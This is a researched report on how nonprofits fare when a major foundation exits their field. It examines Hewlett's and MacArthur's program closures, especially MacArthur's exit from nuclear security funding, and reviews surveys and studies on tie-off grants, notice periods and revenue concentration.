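In the program's final year, Hewlett made two small grants that show some concern for what came next. In July 2004 it gave $19,670 for fundraising training (Hewlett Foundation, *National Conference on Peacemaking Conflict Resolution*). In October it gave the field's professional association $20,000 to study a national certification program for mediators, which might have brought in fees (Hewlett Foundation, *Association for Conflict Resolution*). Together the grants came to less than $40,000, in a program that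 had averaged $8 million a year.

At least some of the academic work lasted. George Mason University in Virginia had one of the centers that Hewlett supported to develop the field's theory, according to the CUNY Dispute Resolution Consortium's *DRC Hewlett Theory Center Conference Proceedings*. *Does Our Field Have a Centre?* (Avruch, 2013), written at George Mason nine years after the last grants, describes a field that had grown. By then the university's institute had become a full school. Universities can pay professors from tuition, but mediation groups and professional associations have to find another donor or charge for their services. Avruch's account is a personal reflection from a center that did well, so it is weak evidence of how those groups fared.

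### Changes under Amber Miller

Kramer left at the end of 2023, and Amber Miller became president in 2024. Her largest new program so far is the Emerging Technology and Security Initiative, which the Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced on July 16. The foundation aims to give $100 million through 2031 to protect infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals from attacks that use AI, reduce the security risks of biotechnology and quantum computing, and support rules for these technologies. It had already made $10 million in exploratory grants, some to Stanford's Hoover Institution and Vanderbilt University, and planned another $10 million by the end of 2026.

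With the initiative, Hewlett partly returns to a field it had just left. Kramer's cybersecurity program spent more than $130 million over ten years, according to Inside Philanthropy's *It's the One Big Foundation Taking on Cybersecurity Threats*, and few other foundations worked on the subject. Informing Change's *Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation Executive Summary* (2024) describes a "long-planned exit" in which Hewlett helped grantees strengthen their organizations and raise money elsewhere. Eli Sugarman, who directed the cybersecurity program, now leads the new initiative. Former cybersecurity grantees may therefore have another chance at Hewlett money, but any that dismissed their specialists when the program ended would have to rebuild that expertise.

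Under Miller, the Hewlett Foundation (2026) also announced $19 million in June for groups working to strengthen civic participation.

Two older programs are under review. The larger, Gender Equity and Governance, works on reproductive health, women's economic opportunities and responsive government in Africa, Mexico and the United States. It awarded $148.5 million in 2024, almost a quarter of Hewlett's $631 million total, according to Inside Philanthropy's *William and Flora Hewlett Foundation* (2026). The foundation warned in a job notice that the review might change the program's scope and structure "in 2026 and beyond."

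The education program is also rewriting its strategy to include learning in libraries, museums and workplaces as well as schools. Grantees that specialize in its older subjects could lose funding even if the education budget stays the same. Hewlett's racial justice work is set to end in 2031, when a ten-year commitment made under Kramer runs out, so closing it then would not be a reset.

According to the Hewlett Foundation's *Working together to plan what's ahead for our Education Program*, every program reviews its strategy every few years, and the board usually has to reauthorize each one every five years, so these reviews don't prove that Miller wants to drop the programs. The $20 million a year for the new technology initiative is about 3 percent of what Hewlett gave in 2024, so it doesn't require large cuts either.

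If Hewlett cuts part of the gender program and blames weak results, grantees can check when the foundation collected those results and whether it had defined success beforehand. They can also check whether the parts it kept had equally weak results but were closer to Miller's interests. If so, the results would not explain the choice.

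## What happened when the main funder of nuclear security work left

Before the MacArthur Foundation left nuclear security, it supplied between a third and a half of the field's philanthropic money. The field consists mostly of think tanks, university centers and advocacy groups that study nuclear weapons policy and try to influence governments. MacArthur decided at the end of 2020 to leave and made its last payments at the end of 2023. Its exit was much harder to absorb than the closure of Hewlett's Nonprofit Marketplace Initiative, which cost GiveWell less than 7 percent of its budget.

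### MacArthur's share of the field

The most specific estimate of MacArthur's share of nuclear security funding comes from Longview, a philanthropic group that entered the field because MacArthur was leaving. It cites the Peace and Security Funding Index, which tracked $51.9 million in grants in 2018, 54 percent of it from MacArthur. Matthew Bunn, who directs a nuclear policy program at Harvard, told Politico that MacArthur had been providing 40 to 55 percent of non-government funding worldwide (Bender, *‘A big blow’*, 2021). A 2022 opinion piece in the Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Nuclear weapons are an ever present danger*, put the share at nearly 60 percent for the previous year.

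*The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) estimated that private philanthropy spent about $47 million a year on nuclear issues. MacArthur's grants averaged about $15 million a year from 2014 to 2020, or 32 percent of that total. Alexandra Toma ran the Peace and Security Funders Group, a donor network that keeps the main database on the field.

Figures for a single year can be misleading, because a foundation may award several years of money at once. The 54 percent for 2018 works out to $28 million, well above the $17.5 million a year that MacArthur averaged from late 2014 to mid-2020. The 60 percent figure covers 2021, when MacArthur was making large final grants. To replace MacArthur, other donors had to increase their giving by about half if its true share was 32 percent, or more than double it if the share was 54 percent.

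### From broad support to one goal

The MacArthur Foundation started a formal program on international peace and security in 1984. According to its *Nuclear Challenges* page, the foundation spent $460 million on nuclear security over three decades. In Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*, Valerie Chang, who led the program at the end, credits early grantees with contributing to the Nunn-Lugar program. Through Nunn-Lugar, the United States helped secure nuclear weapons and materials left over from the Soviet Union.

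Julia Stasch inherited 18 programs when she became president in 2014 and cut them back to make room for the Big Bets. The nuclear Big Bet had a much narrower goal than the old program. It aimed to end the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials used in nuclear weapons, and to eliminate existing stocks.

*Nuclear Challenges* (2020), an evaluation by the consulting firm ORS Impact, sets out the theory of change. Grantees would develop policy proposals, bring officials from rival countries together and train more experts. By 2025, this would help stabilize the "nuclear regime," the treaties, agreements and norms that restrain nuclear weapons. Governments could then negotiate an agreement on weapons material by 2030.

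The plan dated from the Obama years, when countries were giving up nuclear material after a series of summits. After Donald Trump won the 2016 election, MacArthur's board approved a shift toward protecting existing treaties. The foundation spent more on this but didn't significantly change its methods or expected results, even though much of the work grantees could now do was to slow the decline. By June 2020, it had made 228 grants worth $100.8 million to 88 organizations.

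### What the evaluators judged

MacArthur hired ORS Impact in November 2017. The firm's September 2020 report, based on evidence collected between May 2019 and June 2020, was favorable about the first steps in the theory. Grantees had produced credible proposals, kept informal talks going between hostile governments, and contributed to some national decisions, including the closure of a plutonium plant in South Carolina and American funding for research into submarine fuel made without weapons-grade uranium.

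The later steps were not happening. The United States had withdrawn from several agreements, and a proposed treaty to stop production of weapons material had stalled. ORS Impact found no clear "line of sight" to a stable regime by 2025 unless political conditions improved and MacArthur changed both its theory and its grants. It found none to the 2030 agreement either.

The evaluators did not recommend that MacArthur leave nuclear security. They listed work that still looked promising, such as supporting the conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and planning for the risks of new reactor designs. In its summary, the foundation described the evaluation as one of several inputs to the board's review and warned that applying the findings to the wider field, or to grantees' work in general, would be a misuse.

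The evaluation assessed only one strategy, which had two deadlines, but the board ended all nuclear grantmaking. MacArthur could have dropped its goal on weapons material and returned to the broader support it gave before 2015.

### Why MacArthur left the whole field

Chang said that data from several sources, including grantees and outside experts, showed no clear path to the Big Bet's goal. That is a good reason to abandon the goal, but Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, asked why MacArthur did not then move its money to nuclear work with better prospects. The foundation told Politico that it based the decision on several factors, but Bender reported only the lack of a clear path to the goal.

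Joan Rohlfing, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a large nonprofit that MacArthur funded, offered another explanation when she answered readers' questions online. She noted that John Palfrey, who became MacArthur's president in 2019, had set out to review the foundation's priorities, as new presidents do. Knowledge of nuclear issues among the leadership and the board had faded since the Cold War. Then Emma Belcher, the head of the nuclear program, left in 2020 to run the Ploughshares Fund, another nuclear grantmaker. Rohlfing said that by mid-2020 nobody was left inside MacArthur to argue for the work, and the foundation chose to put its money into climate and social justice.

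Rohlfing was an outsider and said she could not speak for MacArthur. She may also exaggerate the lack of advocates, since the program still had senior staff who knew the field well. But unlike the evaluation, her account explains why MacArthur chose to leave rather than change its strategy.

The dates suggest that both the evaluation and the change of president contributed to MacArthur's exit. The foundation hired its evaluators more than a year before Palfrey became president, so he did not commission them to justify a decision he had already made. Their findings probably led MacArthur to drop its goal on weapons material, and Palfrey's arrival probably made a full exit more likely.

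The time limit explains MacArthur's exit less well than it first seems to. All four of Stasch's Big Bets were supposed to end, but the nuclear program ended earlier than originally planned, according to a footnote in the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024). John Tierney, who runs the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, told Inside Philanthropy that he had not expected the decision and doubted that anyone else he knew in the field had.

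Critics also objected to judging this kind of work by a deadline. Kimball pointed out that people had been trying to stop production of weapons material since the 1960s, so five to ten years was never likely to be enough. Bunn gave an example of how much such work can matter on the rare occasions when it succeeds. He thought a reasonable case could be made that without the groups MacArthur funded, the Senate would not have ratified New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons.

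In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, Michael Krepon went further and called every year without a nuclear war a success for grantmaking. Krepon had worked on arms control with MacArthur's support, and a former MacArthur vice president agreed with him in the comments. But by this standard a program could fail only if a nuclear war broke out, so a foundation could never use it to decide when to stop. MacArthur was right to want another measure. Its evaluators had already found one, the national policy decisions that grantees influenced, and by that measure the program was doing fairly well.

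MacArthur may also have been unlucky in its timing. The evaluators finished gathering evidence before the 2020 election and called its result a major uncertainty. In January 2021, weeks after MacArthur decided to leave, Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin agreed to extend New START for five years. But in the longer run, the evaluators' pessimism was justified. The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving no enforceable limits on nuclear arsenals for the first time since the 1970s, according to *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control* (Kroenig and Marine, 2026).

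### MacArthur's principles for leaving

Several years earlier, MacArthur had worked out how to end programs. In 2015 Stasch was closing its work on housing, juvenile justice, conservation and reproductive health, and she did not want to improvise. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* reports that program officers helped her draw up principles for choosing how to end a program, based on the disruption the ending was likely to cause. The options closely resembled the foundation's later categories of ending, exit and legacy, plus a fourth, the capstone. Staff set the size and length of tie-off grants in close consultation with each grantee, and MacArthur could spend more on closing a longstanding program than it had on running it.

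Staff also stressed that losing a grant did not mean the grantee had performed poorly. Stasch later said she would pay more attention to the program officers, who had to end relationships they had built over many years.

### The final $30 million

In February 2021 MacArthur emailed grantees that it was leaving nuclear security, and staff followed up with calls. Not everyone seems to have understood the message at once, because Tierney wrote that July that he had learned of the decision in late spring. According to the program officers Kalionzes and Schlater, the foundation decided on its final (capstone) grants in June 2022, and the last projects ended in mid-2024, more than three years after the announcement.

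The MacArthur Foundation counts 52 capstone grants worth $30 million. Most of the money went to four kinds of work, which ORS Impact rated on a scale of no, some, mixed or good progress.

| Purpose | Amount | Grantees | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring new people and organizations into the field | $5.5 million | 13 | Mixed |
| Challenge deterrence theory, the idea that fear of retaliation prevents nuclear war | $4.3 million | 5 | Some |
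| Reduce the security risks of building more nuclear power plants | $3.1 million | 5 | Some |
| Give flexible support to the field's core organizations | $12.8 million | 10 | Good |

MacArthur cut its spending to about $10 million a year during the capstone, from an average of $17.5 million under the Big Bet. Only the grants in the last row were mainly for keeping existing organizations going, and they went to ten organizations, compared with the 88 funded under the Big Bet. MacArthur also gave $2.6 million in final grants to other organizations from the earlier strategy, according to the foundation's *$21 million to support a stronger more diverse nuclear field*.

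The ten core organizations received an average of about $430,000 a year for three years, with few restrictions. Some capstone grantees used their grants to prepare for MacArthur's departure. Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater mention one that persuaded an individual donor to match its grant and another that proposed to endow a permanent fellowship.

The other three rows total almost exactly as much as the support for core organizations. MacArthur hoped that a more diverse field would do better in policy debates and in raising money. It may eventually, but diversifying the field meant recruiting newcomers just as its largest funder was leaving. A few grantees told the evaluators that women and people of color who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. This comes from only a few interviews, but one would expect it when organizations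 with shrinking budgets let their newest staff go.

### How large was the gap?

In June 2022, Toma estimated that the field would be short by about $5 million a year once the capstone grants ended. She started with MacArthur's $15 million and subtracted the $10 million she expected Longview to give. On these assumptions, annual philanthropic funding would fall about 11 percent, from $47 million to $42 million.

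This estimate was optimistic. Longview had said it had no fixed budget and could make $10 million in grants if its staff found enough good opportunities. Its first grant was $1.6 million to the Council on Strategic Risks, a research group in Washington. The Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had also planned to put about $10 million a year into the field, which may have been the money Toma was counting on. FTX collapsed in November 2022. Without any of that $10 million, the gap would be $15 million and the field would have about $32 million a year, a drop of almost a third.

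Longview would not have funded the same organizations even if it had replaced all of MacArthur's funding, because it wanted to refocus the field on the most extreme risks, such as a war between the United States and Russia or China. A group working on plutonium storage could lose its MacArthur grant and have little to offer Longview. Toma's map of the field also showed that several organizations had few major funders apart from MacArthur.

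Beyond the lost funding, she predicted with "very high confidence" a massive and possibly irreversible loss of expertise. But she also saw some benefit in a shake-up. She wrote that funders sometimes keep a favorite organization barely alive for years, and that some groups might do better to merge or close.

Few other large donors remained, mainly the Carnegie Corporation of New York and the Ploughshares Fund. An opinion piece in The Hill lists seven foundations that had left before MacArthur, including Ford, Hewlett and Rockefeller. The list may wrongly include the Skoll Foundation, which later told Inside Philanthropy that it was still funding nuclear work and had no plans to change. Belcher hoped to attract technology entrepreneurs, since traditional foundations had been losing interest for years.

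### What happened to the grantees

ORS Impact interviewed grantees and outside experts between December 2022 and July 2024 for the MacArthur Foundation's capstone evaluation. All ten core organizations had tried to raise new money, and nearly half had found some. The published summary gives no amounts, so the new money may have replaced all of MacArthur's funding or only a small fraction of it. Most of the ten worried about whether they could keep operating as they had. A couple felt that their organization or the field was in crisis, and a couple were confident.

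These were the grantees that MacArthur had chosen to protect. The evaluation has little information on the dozens of organizations that had received Big Bet money but were left out of the capstone, and they were probably worse off. It also ended just as the last projects were closing, before most grantees had spent a full year without MacArthur funding.

Several well-known grantees published how much they had at stake.

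| Organization | MacArthur grant | Annual budget | Grant as share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation | $335,000 a year | About $1.2 million | 28% |
| Arms Control Association | $400,000 for one year | $1.6 million | 25% |
| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | $700,000, length not stated | $2.8 million | 25% if for one year, 12.5% if for two |

The first row comes from an appeal to supporters by Tierney (2021), also titled *'A big blow'*, and the second from the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*. Bunn's program at Harvard, which MacArthur included among the core organizations, was more exposed than any of these because it relied on MacArthur for more than half of its funding. The Nuclear Threat Initiative was one of MacArthur's largest grantees but got only a small part of its budget from the foundation.

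All three organizations in the table still exist. The Center was publishing commentary in November 2026, the Bulletin has published throughout the year, and the Arms Control Association published *The Vanishing Infrastructure of Arms Control* (2026) in its magazine this month. Tierney described the loss with "considerable urgency" when asking for donations in 2021, but a few years later he told Inside Philanthropy that the Center was "very stable" and would adjust. Ploughshares, which received capstone money to bring new people into the field, is also still operating and asking for year-end gifts.

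An organization can keep publishing with half its former staff, so survival doesn't rule out serious cuts. Rohlfing expected painful staff cuts and some closures, but there seems to be no public count of either. Toma noted in 2022 that two campaign groups, Global Zero and Beyond the Bomb, were about to merge, but she did not attribute the merger to MacArthur's exit. There also seems to be no published total for the field's funding in 2025 or 2026, so it is impossible to say whether Toma's $5 million, the $15 million calculated without Longview, or some other figure was closest to the real gap.

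### Did the principles limit the damage?

The long notice and flexible money probably helped the ten core organizations. They had almost three years' notice, and La Piana thinks an organization often needs two years to replace lost funds. The money was flexible enough to pay for fundraising, and nearly all of these grantees said they were grateful for it. An organization that lost a quarter of its income overnight in early 2021 would have been in much greater trouble.

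The principles were less suited to protecting a field because they mostly concerned how badly each grantee would suffer if its own grant stopped. In nuclear security, all the grantees had to seek replacement money from the same few donors at the same time. A tie-off grant gives an organization more time to search but doesn't increase the number of donors. MacArthur did talk to other funders about the gap, but ORS Impact still found that the field would have far fewer resources.

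The foundation's staff drew similar lessons. They told the evaluators that a foundation should start a program with a concrete plan for ending it, be unambiguous in what it tells people, and keep coordinating with the funders that remain. Stasch's principles for leaving programs had existed since 2015, but MacArthur had not planned how it would leave this one.

MacArthur could also have kept funding the field on a smaller scale. Supporting the ten core organizations at the capstone rate would have cost about $4.3 million a year, which the foundation could have afforded. In February 2025 it promised to increase its giving by $150 million over two years in response to cuts in American foreign aid (Beaty 2025, *The MacArthur Foundation will increase giving by $150 million*). Supporting the ten organizations would have used less than 6 percent of that increase.

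Palfrey answers that a foundation that never ends programs cannot change with the times or fund new kinds of grantees. This is fair, because grantees in every field MacArthur leaves could make the same request for a few million dollars a year. But the case for granting it is stronger when no other donor is likely to step in and the expertise takes decades to rebuild. Arms control experts are also needed at unpredictable times. The United States, Russia and China held their first three-way summit in November 2026, nearly three years after MacArthur's last payment.

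## What surveys and statistical studies show about losing a major funder

Journalists and evaluators have written mostly about the best-known grantees of the Gates, Ford, Hewlett and MacArthur foundations. Surveys and statistical studies cover a wider range of organizations in less detail. The surveys suggest that foundations think they end funding more carefully than their grantees say they do. The statistical studies are mostly about nonprofit finances in general, and their findings conflict on whether relying on one source of income harms nonprofits.

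### Who took part in the research

Most research on foundation exits relies on what foundation staff say. The main exception is a survey by Behrens and Gordillo at the Johnson Center for Philanthropy. In 2018 they invited 407 members of Independent Sector and got complete answers from 26 nonprofits and 17 foundations. Eighteen of the nonprofits had lost funding because a foundation left or changed its strategy.

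The California Endowment paid for a study of other foundations' exits while planning to end its own ten-year program in local communities. The study, *Exiting From Large-Scale Initiatives* (Cao Yu, Jhawar and Berman, 2017), draws on interviews with 30 leaders from 17 foundations. Only a handful of them had been through a complete exit from this kind of program.

For her 2017 article *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (not the Inside Philanthropy article of the same name), Barbara Kibbe of the S. D. Bechtel, Jr. Foundation interviewed 19 people about more than a dozen exits. *Conceptualizing responsible exits in conservation philanthropy* draws on interviews with 47 people who had experience at 36 foundations that fund ocean conservation, two of which also paid for the research.

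*MacArthur's Population and Reproductive Health Grantmaking* (Chowdhury, 2020) gives the foundation staff's account of leaving a field in which MacArthur had spent $372 million. *When Shift Happens* (Bell, Teleki and Vazquez, 2025), the journal article on which their 2026 post is based, proposes seven principles for leaving responsibly.

| Study | People consulted | Grantees' part |
|---|---|---|
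| Behrens and Gordillo | 17 foundations and 26 nonprofits | 18 had lost funding through an exit or a change in strategy |
| Cao Yu and colleagues | 30 leaders from 17 foundations | None |
| Kibbe | 19 funders, grantees, intermediaries and consultants | Some |
| Ocean conservation study | 47 people with experience at 36 foundations | None |
| Chowdhury | MacArthur staff and key grantees | Some, all funded by MacArthur |
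| Bell and colleagues | Foundation staff and nonprofit leaders | Some |

Grantees who take part may also not be candid. A foundation employee told Behrens and Gordillo that nonprofits don't give honest feedback because they worry about future funding. As in the BUILD evaluation, organizations that had closed could not answer.

### Funders and grantees describe different exits

Behrens and Gordillo asked both groups about the same parts of an exit.

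| Statement | Foundations agreeing | Nonprofits agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation helped grantees strengthen their organizations | 64% | 6% |
| The grant agreement mentioned the exit | 53% | 6% |
| The foundation gave general operating support during the exit | 43% | 28% |
| The foundation used grantees' feedback | Nearly 50% | About 20% |
| Grantees depended on the foundation | 71% | 33% |
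| The foundation was transparent about the process | 47% | 72% |

Surprisingly, the last row shows that nonprofits rated their funders' openness higher than the foundations rated their own. On the other practical steps, foundations gave a more favorable account than nonprofits did.

Behrens and Gordillo could not match the nonprofits with the foundations that had left them, so the two groups may have been describing different exits. Foundations that had thought hard about leaving and nonprofits with a grievance may also have been more willing to take part. These differences in who answered could explain much of the gap.

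Nearly 90 percent of the foundations with a formal exit plan said that grantees had contributed to it, but no nonprofit said it had been involved in one. Part of this gap probably comes from what each side counts as consultation. In follow-up interviews, four foundations said grantees had influenced the process, but the only conversation they described having with grantees about it was the one in which they told them they were leaving.

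Of the 18 nonprofits, nearly 80 percent said the exit had harmed their organization or its work, and more than 60 percent reduced or ended programs. If the 18 were a random sample, the true share harmed could plausibly be from about 52 to 94 percent. They were not, so the uncertainty is larger.

Most of these nonprofits did not think they depended on the foundation that left, yet most cut programs. This can happen because a grant that supplies 10 percent of an organization's income may pay for an entire program, so losing it can end the program without closing the organization.

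The survey also provides weak evidence that grantees find a reset less fair than a closure. On a scale from 1 to 7, the 15 nonprofits that had lost money to a change in strategy gave their funders an average of 4.4 for fair treatment. The average was 6.7 among nonprofits whose funder was closing, but there were only three of them. Grantees may see a reset as less fair because the foundation still has money and gives it to somebody else, while a foundation that closes drops everyone.

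### How much notice grantees get

Foundation staff and grantees agree that a funder should tell grantees early and keep its message consistent. The foundations in the Johnson Center survey most often said they gave two to three years' notice, while the nonprofits were more likely to report a year or less. Both nonprofits that gave follow-up interviews had received less than three months' notice.

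One grantee had received grants for eight or nine years and expected more. It had to change its staffing, programs and goals and start emergency fundraising. Its representative thought the disruption had probably cost more than the grant was worth.

Foundations took an average of four years between deciding to leave and awarding the last grant, with a range from nine months to ten years. Like MacArthur's exit periods, this interval is not the same as the amount of notice grantees received.

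Sometimes the staff who deal with grantees get little warning themselves. Kibbe describes a program whose staff learned of the exit about three weeks before they were due to see all the grantees at a conference. At another foundation, the staff believed the program had ten years, but the board had committed to five. When the five years ended, the board declined to renew it, and only two of the ten grantees could continue the work as planned.

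Staff turnover makes this worse. More than half of the nonprofits the Johnson Center surveyed saw their program staff change during the exit, and many said the message kept changing too.

The evidence is less clear on what a foundation should say before it has decided. A Ford representative told Cao Yu and colleagues how hard it was to tell groups that nobody yet knew whether they would get another grant. Bell and colleagues warn that very early news can cause needless stress, but a grantee told Kibbe that it would rather hear early, even if the foundation was still unsure. A representative of the Mott Foundation said a funder can say "yes," "no" or "we don't know," but should never say "maybe," because grantees hear that as hope.

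Bell and colleagues recommend reducing grants over at least a year wherever possible, but La Piana thinks many organizations need two years or more. The Skillman Foundation in Detroit, where Laila Bell works, reduced its grants over three years. Bell told Grantmakers In Health, an association of health funders, that Skillman gave more to the groups it expected to suffer most, such as small grassroots organizations.

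### Why notice alone may not be enough

The MacArthur Foundation ended its work on young people's sexual and reproductive health over 12 to 15 months and made final grants to 22 organizations across its India, Mexico, Nigeria and international portfolios. Chowdhury concedes that this period may have been too short.

The results differed by country. In Mexico at least one grantee closed, and some groups in Mexico and Nigeria dropped their youth work and found money for other subjects. Indian grantees won significant support from other donors and continued to thrive. Grantees in all three countries had about as much notice that they would lose the funder, but new donors were entering the field in India, while few others funded it in Mexico or Nigeria. The number of other donors explains the difference better than notice does, although the countries differ in many other ways.

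MacArthur took about three years to end its work on maternal health in each country. In India it paid Dasra, an organization that advises donors and nonprofits, to train grantees in fundraising and financial planning. Only eight of the 20 grantees in the final Indian portfolio found other money for related work. Former grantees were also broadening into women's health or primary care as the government's priorities changed, so the other 12 did not necessarily fail.

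In Nigeria, small national organizations suffered more than international ones. Larger donors such as the Gates Foundation preferred to fund international groups, so new funding for the same subject did not necessarily reach the organizations that had lost grants.

### Final grants and help with fundraising

Tie-off grants, the final grants funders make after deciding to leave, are common. Funders made them in nearly all the cases Kibbe studied, and both funders and grantees were most satisfied when the grants were generous and flexible. Half of the foundations in the Johnson Center survey said their final grant was between $250,000 and $500,000. *Heading for the Exit?* (Bissell, Jarvis and Christel, 2021) reports an emerging consensus in favor of multiyear tie-off grants among members of the Transparency and Accountability Initiative, a group of funders.

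MacArthur's reproductive health staff gave a tie-off grant if it would bring the work to a logical conclusion, if one more grant could help a mature project reach its goals, if refusing would seriously damage MacArthur's or the grantee's reputation, or if a sudden end to funding would hurt the organization. Only the last of these reasons is mainly about the grantee's finances. A well-run organization early in its project might therefore have a weaker claim than one about to finish.

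General operating support helps nonprofits during a funder's exit but is hard to replace afterward. Nonprofits told Behrens and Gordillo that losing it was especially difficult. That difficulty is a reason to plan for the end of the support, but hardly to withhold it. Skillman added separate money for needs such as planning and fundraising, because nonprofits often spend everything they have on the people they serve.

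When funders pay for fundraising help at the end of their support, it seems to work badly. One funder told Kibbe that none of its grantees had worked successfully with the consultants it provided. That funder had created most of these organizations, so few of them had ever needed to find another donor. A second funder was also disappointed by fundraising training, and did better by bringing new donors to the work.

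Personal introductions are more promising, but they can fail too. Five foundations in the Johnson Center survey helped grantees look for money, and four of them introduced grantees to other foundations. Two foundations said in interviews that the search was difficult and not always successful. According to Cao Yu and colleagues, few foundations had committed the staff time needed to engage other funders from the beginning.

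A foundation that dominates a field can also make it harder for its grantees to find new funders. One funder told Kibbe that its central role had put other donors off because they thought the field was already taken care of. Bissell and colleagues describe a departing funder that tried to help by surveying its grantees' finances and telling other donors which grantees were in the greatest danger.

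None of these studies compares grantees that received a particular kind of help with similar grantees that did not. The ocean conservation study, for example, lists 52 "best practices" that funders had followed or would recommend, but it did not test whether grantees did better when funders followed them. All this advice is still plausible, and much of it comes from people who have managed exits.

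### How researchers measure concentration

Grantees advised one another, in Kibbe's interviews, to avoid depending on one or a few funders. The statistical research on this advice usually relies on a concentration index, the Hirschman-Herfindahl index, which economists also use to measure how far a few companies dominate a market. Researchers square each source's share of an organization's income and add the results:

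*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

An organization with a single source of income has an index of 1. If three foundations supply 60, 20 and 20 percent of an organization's income, the index is 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.44. With four equal sources, it is 0.25.

The result depends on what counts as a source. American nonprofits' public tax returns report income by type, such as contributions, fees and investment returns, but generally do not name the donors. Most studies therefore calculate the index from types of income, and this can hide a lead funder completely.

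| Organization's income | Largest funder's share | Index by funder | Index by type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three foundations giving 60%, 20% and 20% | 60% | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| One foundation giving 50%, and fees from many clients | 50% | About 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 people giving equal amounts | 0.1% | 0.001 | 1.00 |

The first and third organizations look equally concentrated when measured by type of income. But the first would lose 60 percent of its income if its lead funder left, while the third would lose very little if any one donor left. The second looks more diversified than the third, although one decision could halve its income. Studies that use this index can suggest whether a charity should add fees to its donations, but they offer little evidence about the risk of relying on one foundation for most of those donations.

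### Concentration, stability and growth

The argument for having several funding sources comes from investing. If each donor has a 10 percent chance of leaving in a given year, an organization with one donor has a 10 percent chance of losing all its income. With four equal donors that decide independently, the chance of losing all of them falls to one in 10,000, but the chance of losing at least one rises to 34 percent. Diversifying makes losses more frequent but usually smaller, and the expected loss is 10 percent of income in both cases.

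Having several donors protects a grantee less if they leave together. Bissell and colleagues report that some program staff feared that if another funder left, their own foundation would question its grants. Four donors that share a theory of change, or that watch one another closely, may offer little more safety than one.

Deborah Carroll and Keely Stater's *Revenue Diversification in Nonprofit Organizations* (2009) found that American nonprofits with more evenly balanced types of income had steadier revenue. Grace Chikoto and Daniel Neely's *Building Nonprofit Financial Capacity* (2014) found that nonprofits with more concentrated income grew faster, particularly in total revenue. Both results can be right, because an organization that specializes in one kind of income may become very good at raising it and still have worse years when that source shrinks.

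Diversifying also has costs, because each new kind of income requires its own skills and systems. An analysis in Nonprofit Quarterly found that a nonprofit's main source of revenue predicted its profitability better than its number of sources did, and that few nonprofits ran three or more lines of business. *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services*, a study of 11,335 organizations from 2003 to 2020, found that diversification harmed their financial health.

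*The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Expected Revenue and Volatility* concludes that nonprofits should not take for granted the trade-off that investment theory suggests, in which organizations have to accept lower expected revenue in return for stability.

ChiaKo Hung and Mark Hager pooled 258 estimates from 40 studies in a meta-analysis and found a small positive association between revenue diversification and financial health. They explain in Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health?* that the studies conflict partly because researchers define "financial health" differently. Some measure revenue growth, while others measure volatility, assets or survival, so the small average effect is a poor guide for any single organization.

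Financially healthy nonprofits can afford to hire fundraisers and try new kinds of income, so their health may come before diversification. An association between the two therefore does not prove that diversification makes nonprofits healthier.

William Foster and Gail Fine made the best-known case for concentrated funding in *How Nonprofits Get Really Big* (2007). They identified only 144 American nonprofits founded since 1970 that had reached $50 million in annual revenue. Most had raised the bulk of their money from a single type of source, such as government or corporations, and had organized themselves around that source's needs.

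Foster and Fine's evidence has the same weakness as the early case for small schools, because it comes from organizations that had already succeeded. If relying on one type of income makes an organization's fortunes more variable, organizations that do so will be common both among the largest nonprofits and among those that failed. Foster and Fine also looked at types of income rather than individual funders. A charity that gets all its money from government may have contracts with dozens of agencies, so their finding does not imply that depending on one foundation is safe.

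### Do other donors replace lost grants?

Economists have mostly studied how other donors respond when a charity gains a grant, rather than whether they replace one it loses. Those donors may give less because the charity seems to need their money less (crowding out), or more because they take the grant as a sign that the charity is good (crowding in).

James Andreoni and Abigail Payne studied government grants to more than 8,000 American charities in *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?* (2011). They found that, on average, a $100,000 grant reduced a charity's private donations by about $75,000, almost entirely because the charity cut back its own fundraising. If the effect were equally strong in reverse, a charity that lost a $100,000 grant could recover about $75,000 from private donors by increasing its fundraising.

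A British study is less encouraging. *Do Grants to Charities Crowd Out Other Income?* (Andreoni, Payne and Sarah Smith, 2014) compared charities that won grants funded by the UK National Lottery with charities that applied and were rejected. Officials chose the winners, so the two groups may not have been as alike as the randomly chosen groups in the school admission lotteries. The comparison is still useful because all of these charities wanted a grant and had prepared a proposal.

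Overall, the grants did not crowd out other income. Their benefits could last for several years and were greater for small charities. If winning a grant does not drive other donors away, losing one gives them no particular reason to return. This implies that the charity's income would fall by roughly the full value of the grant, whereas the American result implies a fall of only about a quarter of that value.

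Neither result necessarily holds in reverse, when a charity loses a grant. A charity can cut its fundraising soon after a grant arrives, but after a loss it has to hire fundraisers and rebuild relationships while its income is falling. Kibbe's examples suggest that this is especially hard for organizations that a foundation created.

A new grant shows other donors that a funder approves of the grantee, whereas losing one can make the grantee look risky, as Ford's critics pointed out. Bissell and colleagues therefore advise departing funders to tell other donors when their decision has nothing to do with grantees' performance.

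A major funder's approval sometimes continues to help a grantee after the money ends. MacArthur was the first major donor to the YP Foundation, a youth-led group in India, and Chowdhury credits that support with helping the group win other funding after MacArthur left. This is consistent with the British finding that a grant's benefits can last for years.

Studies of individual grants also leave out the competition for donors that follows a reset, as in nuclear security.

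Foundations sometimes soften the loss by supporting a grantee through another program. The foundations in the Johnson Center survey thought that about 65 percent of the nonprofits they had dropped received other money from them, but fewer than 25 percent of the nonprofits reported receiving any.

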